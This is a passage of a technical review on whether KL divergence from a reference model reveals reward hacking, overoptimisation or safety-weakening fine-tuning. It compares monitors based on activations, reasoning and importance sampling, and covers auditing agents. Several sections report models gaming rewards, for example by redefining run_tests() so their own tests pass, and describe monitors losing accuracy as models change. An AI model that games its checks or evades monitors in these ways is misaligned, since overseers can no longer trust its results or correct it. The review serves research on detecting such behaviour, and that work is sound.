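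The KL curve doesn't bend at the peak either. In these experiments, KL rose throughout reinforcement learning, roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised. They add that some changes to a model raise the KL without affecting either reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot.

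One of their results does support using divergence as a practical limit. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL when trained against the same proxy. A developer who has found this peak once could use it as a stopping point for similar runs. In the same experiments, a KL penalty acted much like stopping early. It didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

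The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. When win rates judged by GPT-4 were used as the true reward, the reinforcement learning formula also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

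Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe divergence depends on the amount of preference data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ the permitted divergence, the achievable gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, there isn't enough data to determine which of the remaining changes are improvements, and extra divergence risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The budget grows logarithmically, so going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, adds only about 6.2 nats. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They also selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model, which kept the divergence below about 9 nats, so the rule still needs testing on models trained by reinforcement learning. Even if it holds there, an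 outside auditor would need to know how much preference data the developer had to apply it.

Their proof also suggests that a low divergence guarantees little. If the true rewards of the reference's replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a model at divergence $K$ can raise the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Reversing the sign of the reward in the proof gives the same limit for a fall. At 2 nats, the average reply could therefore be two standard deviations better or worse than the reference's average. Two standard deviations worse would put it below about 98% of the reference's replies.

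### Language models that learn to cheat

Overoptimisation against a reward model is usually gradual, but in programming tasks a model can find a loophole and begin using it within a few dozen training steps. In the experiments of *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B earned a reward for solving programming problems. The model was told in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but not that it could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

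Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its replies. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, 79% of replies passed only the model's own tests, and another 14% were correct but overwrote the tests. The same training without the loophole produced almost no cheating.

The report gives no KL curve for these runs, and none seems to have been published for any of the language-model runs of 2025 and 2026 in which hacking emerged. But the rate of cheating puts a lower limit on the divergence. Sorting replies into those that overwrite the tests and those that don't cannot increase the KL, so the divergence between the trained and reference models' whole replies must be at least as large as the divergence between their rates of overwriting.

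| Replies that overwrite the tests | Minimum deployed-first divergence per reply |
|---|---|
| 0.09% (before training) | 0 |
| 1% | 0.015 nats |
| 10% | 0.38 nats |
| 20% | 0.90 nats |
| 50% | 2.8 nats |
| 93% (after training) | 6.3 nats |

A KL curve for the finished model would have to show at least 6.3 nats, but this could be easy to miss if the curve is plotted per token. Over a 500-token reply it is only 0.013 nats per token, about a quarter of the 0.05 in the earlier example of a harmless change in tone. When the model cheats in 1% of replies, the curve may show almost no change. Both this project and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) count a run as hacking once cheating replies outnumber correct ones. If the model solves a fifth of the problems, this happens when the minimum KL is about 0.9 nats.

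The clean run also diverges from the starting model. If training raised its accuracy from 12% to 20%, the same calculation would give a minimum divergence of only 0.03 nats, but the actual divergence also includes every change in style, length and formatting. The hacking run may well end up further from the starting model than the clean run, but without both curves nobody can tell by how much, or whether the gap appears early enough to serve as a warning.

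Other experiments suggest that a divergence threshold from one run wouldn't transfer to the next. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as the judge of its replies. They planted a known flaw in the judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 for a particular feature, such as praising one's own answer, and separately tracked the score without the bonus. Hacking emerged in six of eight runs. In the runs on health questions, the earliest onset was at step 68 and the latest at step 460. Divergence would be nearly seven times as large at the later onset if it grew in proportion to the number of steps, and about 46 times as large if it grew with the square of the steps, as in the experiments without a KL penalty.

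Features that often appeared in good answers early in training tended to cause hacking sooner, because the model picked them up while learning the task. According to *SimHack* (2026), hacking also develops very differently in the same starting model under different training recipes, and it begins at different times even when researchers repeat a recipe exactly.

Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that KL is insufficient for detecting emerging misalignment during training. It says that KL takes little compute and can reveal a global shift or collapse, but is "fundamentally oblivious to the semantic direction of a policy shift". Its evidence is that severe overoptimisation occurs even under strict KL limits. This shows that a low KL doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but not how often a KL alarm would be right or wrong. The survey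 also describes Polynomaly as able to flag sudden exploitation, which overstates its reliability, given AUCs between 0.45 and 0.89.

### What other monitors detect

Several recent monitors look for signs of hacking itself rather than any difference from a reference. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, examine a model's activations as it writes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used importance sampling to estimate the probability of cheating while it was still rare. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, asked a second model to spot hacking in the first model's written reasoning.

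| Monitor | Result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jensen–Shannon divergence (Pan and colleagues) | AUC 0.45 to 0.89 | A trusted policy and action probabilities |
| Internal activations (Wilhelm and colleagues) | F1 0.76 to 0.96 | Weights and examples of hacking |
| Trend in importance-sampling estimates (EleutherAI) | AUC 0.90, then 1.00 with one more checkpoint | Weights and examples of exploits |
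| Trend in the log-probability of known exploits (EleutherAI) | AUC 0.50, then 0.45 | Log-probabilities and examples of exploits |
| Reading the model's reasoning (Yan and Hewitt) | Flags 18% of hacks, or 85% after special training | The full reasoning |

F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks found, and a perfect score is 1. Unlike AUC, it depends on how common hacking is. The tasks also differ, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods, but the better results came from monitors with far more information than a reference model.

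**Activations.** Wilhelm and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They used a sparse autoencoder to represent the models' activations as a small number of active features, then trained a simple classifier on those features to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifier's output over all tokens and several layers, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.5. They tested it on versions whose fine-tuning data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples, treating GPT-4o's judgement of each reply as correct.

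The lowest F1, 0.76, came from Llama 3.1 8B trained with 5% hacking data. The monitor also scored only 0.784 on the Qwen model trained entirely on hacking examples, even though its classifier had learned from that version. The models cheated because researchers had trained them on examples of cheating from a single dataset, which was also used to train the monitor. A hack that a model discovers by itself could look different internally.

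A developer could also use the reference model to build a probe, which is a simple classifier on activations. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning barely changed the internal directions that represent three concepts, whether or not the model could hack. Their cosine similarity with the original directions stayed at 0.99 or above, where 1 means no change. In *Steering RL Training*, a probe built from the starting model's activations had an AUC of 0.99 before training. When the researchers used it to penalise suspected hacks, it was 80% accurate during training but still prevented hacking in every run. In the runs where the model hacked despite a monitor, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to finish. There were too few such runs to prove that the models were evading the monitors, but in one of them the model began to write much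 longer replies, which the monitor judged inaccurately. Pan and colleagues expected a divergence detector used in training to have the same problem.

The survey describes a sharp drop in the total size of the activations in the model's last layer as hacking sets in, measured against the starting model as a reference. Unlike a change in KL, this drop is supposed to have a particular cause: the model has begun to ignore the user's input in favour of a template that earns reward.

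EleutherAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on solutions to programming problems that exploited flaws in how the solutions were checked. To find exploits while they were still rare, the researchers trained a second copy, the donor, on exploits without any reasoning. When they let the donor reason, its reasoning often led towards cheating. They gave the opening words of this reasoning to the tested model, let it continue, and counted the exploits. They then used importance sampling, weighting each exploit by the probability of the opening words that led to it under the tested model, relative to their probability under the donor.

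The estimates of the exploit rate were very poor at first. At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate was three exploits in a billion replies, but the measured rate was about three in ten thousand. The trend in the estimates was more useful, because the first two or three checkpoints were enough to predict which kinds of exploit would later exceed 10% of replies. However, there were only 16 cases. All six positive cases came from the model trained on exploits, while most of the negative ones came from models trained on other data. EleutherAI itself considers this task much easier than predicting the outcome of a real reinforcement learning run.

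The fourth row of the table is the most relevant to divergence because the change in an exploit's log-probability between two checkpoints is the log-ratio from the KL formula. Although this log-ratio was computed on text already known to be a hack, its trend predicted no better than guessing, possibly because the measurement left out the reasoning a model normally writes first.

**Reasoning.** Yan and Hewitt trained three models on three tasks, using both a correct and a faulty reward for each task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty reward gave higher scores for exceeding it. Models trained on the faulty rewards hacked in 87% of replies on average, and the control models in 5%. The monitor still missed most of the hacks, because the models discussed the prompt's instructions in their reasoning but gave answers that fit the faulty reward. Some models wrote at length about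 staying within the word limit and then produced three times as many words.

To make the reasoning more informative, Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer from the first training run what the reward really favoured. They then repeated the training from the start with that description in half of the prompts. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but the monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially on a task where the model judged other models' answers.

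EleutherAI's results suggest that reading a model's reasoning is least effective for detecting reward hacking early in training. The hacks looked accidental at first and deliberate only later. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no exploit-related words in the reasoning before them, compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits at a later checkpoint.

KL divergence from a reference model can't be expected to distinguish reward hacking from honest learning, since it rises in both cases. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) instead scores how little reasoning a model needs to earn its reward, because using a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the problem. In training runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this score rose sharply when hacking began and stayed flat or fell when the model learned honestly.

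### Departure from accepted behaviour, or learning?

Divergence may reveal reward hacking because the reference, an accepted model, seldom cheats. A model that cheats often must therefore give much more probability to replies that the reference almost never wrote, and deployed-first KL is sensitive to such increases. The auditor needs neither examples of the hack, which the activation and importance-sampling monitors require, nor access to reasoning that may be misleading. Some evidence also suggests that hacking changes a model in an unusual way. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the main directions of the weight updates shifted much more in hacking runs than in clean ones. Restricting training to directions taken from clean runs delayed the hacking. But the paper measured weights,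 and it used the direction of the change, which KL discards.

The argument against using divergence to detect reward hacking is that learning the task also moves a model away from the reference. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments on health questions, training with the unflawed judge raised the model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Both models had moved away from the same starting point, so a divergence threshold loose enough to allow the improved model could easily allow the worse one. Training runs at the UK AI Security Institute have also shown that some hacks need little divergence.

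How strongly a divergence suggests reward hacking depends on what has happened since the reference passed its tests. If the developer says nothing has changed, learning can't explain the divergence, and the auditor has good reason to investigate. If the developer has trained the model further, some divergence is expected, and the question is whether hacking causes more divergence than honest training would have.

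Paired runs could show whether divergence reveals reward hacking. *Steering RL Training* has runs with and without the loophole, and Yan and Hewitt have models trained on correct and faulty rewards. The missing comparison is how far the two models in each pair moved from their common starting point. Researchers would need several runs of each kind, because the random seed alone can change the final divergence.

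The honestly trained model might also be a better reference than the starting model. It and the hacking model have both learned the task, so more of the difference between them would come from the hack. But a developer can train such a reference only after finding and closing the loophole, and by then would have no reason to deploy the model that exploits it.

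## Does divergence separate unsafe fine-tuning from ordinary fine-tuning?

A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records wants to change the model's replies without making it answer requests it used to refuse, such as requests for help with fraud. Changing the replies and weakening the refusals both increase the divergence from the original model. Fine-tuning is unsafe if it weakens refusals, whether or not anyone intended it, and even harmless training data can do this.

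### Larger changes and lost abilities

The best evidence that the size of the change matters comes from research on forgetting, in which a model gets worse at old tasks while learning a new one. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) fine-tuned dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Some copies learned by imitating worked answers (supervised fine-tuning) and others by reinforcement learning. The researchers then measured how far each copy's scores fell on six general benchmarks, and its reference-first KL divergence from the original on prompts from the new task.

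A curve relating forgetting to divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). Other candidates, such as the size of the change in the weights, did not predict forgetting consistently. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, R² reached 0.96. The researchers also worked out which training labels would teach the classifier the new task with the least divergence, and a network trained on those labels forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Deliberately reducing divergence thus reduced forgetting too, which suggests that divergence isn't just a by-product of forgetting.

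Refusals may not behave like other abilities, and none of the six benchmarks contains harmful requests. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, included two sets of safety prompts when they measured forgetting in Llama and Qwen models. They too found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But they averaged the lost accuracy over all the tasks outside the training, so this result doesn't show the effect on refusals alone. In most of their comparisons, removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training the model on its own current outputs.

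In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured divergence on harmful requests directly. They scored each example in Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers, by how strongly it would push a model towards compliance. They then fine-tuned models on either the 1,000 highest-scoring or the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. The original Llama 3 8B gave harmful replies to 5.9% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful prompts. The figure was 1.4% after fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring Dolly examples and 91.0% after fine-tuning on the highest-scoring ones.

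On the same benchmark, the token-by-token KL divergence from the original model stayed very small for models trained on low-risk data but was much larger for models trained on high-risk data, especially in the first few tokens of the reply.

Much of this gap is arithmetic. As with the programming model that learned to overwrite its tests, the change in a behaviour's rate sets a minimum for the divergence. If harmful replies rise from 5.9% to 91.0%, the deployed-first divergence must be at least 2.3 nats per reply, but a fall from 5.9% to 1.4% requires only 0.03 nats. So a model can't lose most of its refusals without diverging noticeably on harmful requests. But a model that refuses just as often in new words also diverges, so divergence alone doesn't show that refusals were lost. Zhang and colleagues compared two groups chosen to be as different as possible and did not test a threshold for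 telling safe fine-tunes from unsafe ones.

### The same data can do very different damage

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the harmfulness of the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for the runs in which training could change all the weights.

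| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of chat messages | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected as risky | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred mathematics problems damaged Qwen's safety almost as much as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but hardly affected Llama's. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast on another benchmark of harmful requests, where fine-tuning on 10,000 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful replies from 12.75% to 23.75% in Llama 3 8B and from 9.5% to 61.75% in Qwen 2.5 7B. An auditor therefore can't assume that fine-tuning is safe just because the data look harmless or were safe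 for another model.

The financial and medical advice rows are examples of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. The 520 test requests range far beyond money and medicine. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code. They also made a comparison dataset in which the insecure code serves an educational purpose, and training on it does not cause broad misbehaviour.

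That pair of datasets is a problem for any monitor that relies only on the size of the divergence. Both fine-tuned models learn to write code that the original would normally avoid, so both should diverge from it on coding questions, and a large divergence there wouldn't identify the dangerous one. The auditor would need to compare the models on questions unrelated to code.

The largest collection of fine-tunes comes from Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and 92 of Gemma 3 12B from the public site Hugging Face. They sent 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to each version and to the two original models, and had a language model rate compliance from 1 to 5.

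In many categories, versions complied more on average than their originals. Qwen versions showed large increases in disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, among other categories. On copyright, both families became safer on average. In many categories, the standard deviation across versions was larger than the average shift. For example, if the average rose by 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the shifts followed a bell curve, about 31% of the versions would have become safer.

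These fine-tunes are not a random sample of ordinary ones. The published list includes 17 Qwen checkpoints from one research group and several models made for safety research, such as a Gemma model trained on insecure code. Some of the variation may therefore come from models that researchers deliberately made worse.

Yoshida and colleagues' results show that a fine-tune can make a model safer in one category and riskier in another. A single divergence averaged over all prompts would combine the two changes. Separate divergences for each category would show where the model had changed, but not whether it had become more or less likely to comply. Yoshida and colleagues did not measure divergence, so their results don't show directly whether it would have identified the riskier versions. But the fine-tunes and the originals are public, so other researchers could calculate these divergences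 and compare them with the compliance ratings.

### Size or direction?

Springer and colleagues argue that the damage depends on the direction in which training moves the weights. They define a model's safety as the average log-probability it gives to ideal replies to safety prompts. If the original model already produces exactly the ideal distribution of replies, the safety lost in fine-tuning is

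$$\Delta u=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of safety prompts, $q$ the original model and $p$ the fine-tuned one. In words, the loss is the reference-first KL divergence on safety prompts. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, it is approximately

$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta.$$

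The Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's replies to those prompts are to each direction of change in the weights.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and $F$ has diagonal entries of 100 and 0.01 and zeros elsewhere. Moving the first weight by 0.1 reduces safety by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 nats. Moving the second by 1 reduces it by ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005 nats. The second change is ten times as large but does a hundredth of the damage. Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe replies and found that real models also have a few very sensitive directions and many insensitive ones.

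Their Overlap Score applies this formula to the actual change in the weights, after compressing it to a manageable size. When training could change all the weights, the score was clearly higher for the risky and harmful datasets than for the benign ones. The exception was the set of Alpaca examples selected as risky, which did serious damage but didn't score clearly higher. With LoRA, which trains only a small add-on, the score didn't clearly separate the datasets. This limitation is serious because Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, and all the fine-tunes that Yoshida and colleagues collected are add-ons of this general kind.

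Springer and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training that starts in a safe direction will bend towards a sensitive direction. Early in training, the decline in safety grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies this minimum decline by 16. A check early in the run could find almost nothing. Their experiments tested the sensitive directions and the Overlap Score, but not the fourth-power law.

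The claim that direction matters more than size is about changes to a model's weights. The accompanying formula treats the loss of safety as the size of the divergence on safety prompts. A change in a sensitive direction produces a large divergence on those prompts, while a change in an insensitive direction may produce a large divergence only on other prompts. An auditor who compares outputs can therefore distinguish the two only by choosing the right prompts.

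Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, studied how much a model must change to fit its training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless questions and answers, including some questions the original model would have refused. For each dataset, they measured how often the original model refused the training questions and how many of 520 harmful requests the fine-tuned model failed to refuse.

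The original model refused 94% of the questions in one dataset and 91% in another. After training, it failed to refuse 5% of the harmful requests when trained on the first dataset and 69% when trained on the second. Across all nine datasets, the rank correlation between the original model's refusal rate and the trained model's failure rate was only 0.10. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a narrow rule that the model could learn from the first dataset and that applied only to the training questions. They say the second dataset had no such rule, so the model became less inclined to refuse in general.

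This pair also suggests that measuring divergence only on the new task, as Shenfeld and colleagues did, may miss differences in how models handle harmful requests. If both fine-tuned models refused 2% of their own training questions, their reference-first divergences on those questions would be at least 3.5 and 3.3 nats per reply. The true values could be higher and further apart, but these minimums don't reflect the fourteenfold difference in unrefused harmful requests.

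The size of the divergence did matter when there was no narrow rule to learn. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues made four datasets with the same 100 answers but different wordings of the questions. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions, respectively. After training, the average harmfulness of replies to the 520 requests was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, again on a scale from 1 to 5. Each result in both experiments comes from a single training run, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

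The researchers also compared weight changes directly, which gave weaker evidence for a harmful direction. Across all the weights examined, the change from their main safety-weakening dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the change from ordinary training on the same answers. The safety-weakening change was only slightly closer than the ordinary change to the changes from two openly harmful datasets (0.14 against 0.11, and 0.30 against 0.29). The gap was somewhat wider in the 5% of weights where the safety-weakening and ordinary changes differed most, but selecting weights for that difference could itself have widened the gap.

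### Which prompts and which tokens

An auditor who checks only a model's refusals on ordinary prompts can miss that its safety has been weakened. Wang and colleagues sent 200 ordinary instructions to a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose safety they had weakened substantially. It refused 3.5% of them, compared with 3.0% for the original. The difference is one reply, which implies a divergence of at least 0.0004 nats. The model may have diverged in other ways on these prompts.

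Where the divergence occurs in a reply also matters. In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of a reply. A model will usually go on to refuse after "I can't" and to help after "Sure". If fine-tuning makes "Sure" more likely, the model can produce the rest of the reply using abilities it already had. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the divergence on harmful requests was largest at the start.

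Suppose a fine-tuned model differs from its original only in the first five tokens of its answers to harmful requests, by 0.45 nats per token. A second model has only the harmless change of tone from the earlier example, which is 0.05 nats per token. Ordinary replies are 400 tokens long, the second model's refusals are 40 tokens long, and one request in a thousand is harmful.

| What the auditor measures | Unsafe model | Model with a new tone |
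|---|---|---|
| Whole replies to ordinary traffic | 0.002 nats | 20 nats |
| Whole replies to harmful requests | 2.25 nats | 2 nats |
| First five tokens of replies to harmful requests | 2.25 nats | 0.25 nats |

The harmless model diverges from the reference about 9,000 times as much as the unsafe one on ordinary traffic, but the two diverge nearly equally on whole replies to harmful requests. Only the first few tokens of those replies clearly separate them. An auditor who finds no separation in one of these measurements may have measured the wrong traffic or the wrong tokens.

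If the auditor already has a set of harmful requests, counting harmful replies with a classifier is simpler, and it shows whether fine-tuning made the model less safe. Exact next-token probabilities can still give an earlier warning, because they can show that openings such as "Sure" have become more likely before any sampled reply contains one. This warning is harder to get from models that write hidden reasoning before they answer, because the decision to help may come long before the first visible token.

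The openings of the training examples are less informative than the openings of the model's replies. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with one that scores training data from only the first ten tokens of each answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 28.5% of requests on one benchmark after training on the Alpaca examples that the ten-token method ranked as riskiest, and to 47.0% after training on those that their own method selected. They think harmless-looking data often does its damage through later parts of long answers.

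### Auditing agents

Some people fine-tune models to be harmful while making the training data and the results of standard safety tests look ordinary. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its models needs to catch these cases before the models are deployed. It has the customer's training data and both the original and fine-tuned models, so it can do more than compare outputs.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to audit fine-tuned models. Claude chose what to investigate and could read the training data, send prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, run a test of 330 harmful requests, and write code. At the end of each audit, it gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

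For each combination of tools, the researchers audited eight harmful and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI models 20 times each, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. The table shows how many audits of harmful models led to an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of audits of benign models.

| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|
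| Replies from both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and replies from both models | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus a harmful-request test adapted to the training data | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All the tools except the standard test | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Comparing the two models' replies was, by itself, almost no better than guessing at random, which would detect about 1% at this threshold. Giving the agent the comparison as well as the training data didn't help either. Detection fell from 23.1% to 20.3%, a drop small enough to be chance, but there was certainly no large gain. The agent did much better once it could use the training data to design a suitable test of the fine-tuned model, because the answers were only informative when it knew what to ask.

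These results don't isolate the value of the original model, because the agent always gained or lost access to both models together. The agent also read replies rather than calculating a divergence. A calculated divergence might detect differences in probability that don't show up in a few samples, but it would depend on the choice of prompts in the same way.

Using more agents with the same information also improved detection. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit each model using only the training data and replies from both models. An eleventh agent then reviewed their work and could investigate further. This raised detection from 20.3% to 50.7% at the same false-positive rate, so a single agent had evidently not made full use of that information.

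The 1% false-positive rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models, and those audits cover only five models. The researchers also set the threshold using the same audits they report results for. Even if the rate is right, most alarms would be false wherever attacks are rare. If 100 of a provider's 100,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, then at the best rates in the table the agent would catch about 56 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 19 would be correct.

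Some of those alarms would still be useful. One of the benign models, trained on text in Kashmiri, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or helpful. Egler and colleagues counted high scores for such models as errors because nobody intended harm. A provider trying to stop attackers would also count them as errors, but one checking whether a model is still safe to release would not.

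## How can a model behave badly while staying close to its reference?

A small divergence gives some reassurance, because it limits how much a model's behavior can differ from its reference's. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to reward hacking. If two models have a KL divergence of $K$ nats over whole replies, averaged over the prompts, the share of replies that hack the reward can't differ between them by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$. The same limit holds for any other kind of reply.

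| Divergence per reply | Largest possible change in the share of any kind of reply |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 nats | 1 percentage point |
| 0.02 nats | 10 percentage points |
| 0.5 nats | 50 percentage points |
| 2 nats or more | No limit |

The true limit is stricter for behaviour that the reference hardly ever shows. If the reference gives a harmful reply once in a million times and the divergence is 0.02 nats, the deployed model can give one at most about 0.3% of the time. A service that writes a million replies a day could still produce nearly 3,000 harmful ones daily.

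Moya and colleagues add that the inequality limits how much a model changes but not in which direction, and that it keeps hacking rare only if the reference rarely hacks. The inequality is also useful only when the divergence over whole replies is small, and many published figures are far too large. For example, it guarantees nothing about the GPT-2 model that writes positive film reviews, whose divergence is 6.76 nats. There are five further arguments about how a model can do harm even though its divergence looks small.

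### Small changes in action can add up

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) trained policies in several simulators, including one for giving insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patients' health, but the proxy prioritizes cutting the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy can give only slightly less insulin than the reference at each decision and still leave patients with glucose far outside the healthy range.

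Suppose an insulin pump gives a dose every five minutes, the doses vary independently around an average, and a new policy lowers that average by a tenth of a standard deviation. For two bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations, so each dose contributes 0.005 nats. Over the 288 doses in a day, the reductions add up to 28.8 times the standard deviation of a single dose, while the standard deviation of the daily total is about 17 times that of a single dose. The patient's daily insulin is therefore lower on average by 1.7 standard deviations of the daily total. A detector like Pan and colleagues', which averages the distance between action probabilities, could easily miss this.

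Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing where the policies end up. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state $s$ while taking each action $a$:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P_t(s,a).$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. In the diabetes simulator, the occupancy measure describes how often each combination of glucose level and dose occurs, so it changes a lot if patients' glucose drifts out of range.

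They also prove that penalties on actions alone can't guarantee safety. These penalties are based on how much two policies' action probabilities differ at each step, measured by KL or a similar divergence. For any such penalty, even if the proxy correlates strongly but not perfectly with the true reward, there is a task in which some policy scores higher than the reference on the proxy minus the penalty but earns less true reward. The proof uses a bad state that a policy can enter but never leave. If the reference has a 0.1% chance of entering it at each step and the new policy has a 0.2% chance, the divergence is only 0.0004 nats per step. After 500 steps, the reference has a 39% chance of being in the bad state and the new policy has a 63% chance.

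Their other recommendation is to replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}-1\right],$$

which averages the ratio of the probabilities instead of its logarithm. In the cleaning-products example it is 0.21. For the phrase that rises from one in a million replies to one in a hundred, it is about 100, although KL rates the two changes almost equally. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages acts that the reference would almost never perform much more strongly than a KL penalty does.

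The table compares the usual KL penalty on actions with a chi-squared penalty on occupancy. It gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, at the penalty strength that worked best.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
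| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In the glucose task, the KL penalty prevented disaster but left the policy slightly worse than the reference. Nearly all of the improvement there came from applying the penalty to occupancy instead of actions, since KL on occupancy scored −48.9 while chi-squared on actions scored only −74.8. The tomato-watering task required both the switch to occupancy and the switch to chi-squared, because either one alone scored below 7. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs.

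These results are for penalties in training, but one of the theorems could help an auditor. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference's own behaviour, and measure gains over the reference in standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ compares the occupancy measures. If the correlation is 0.8 and $\chi^2$ is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees nothing, since the true reward could have fallen by 0.125. The auditor could estimate the correlation while testing the reference, before anyone trains the new version.

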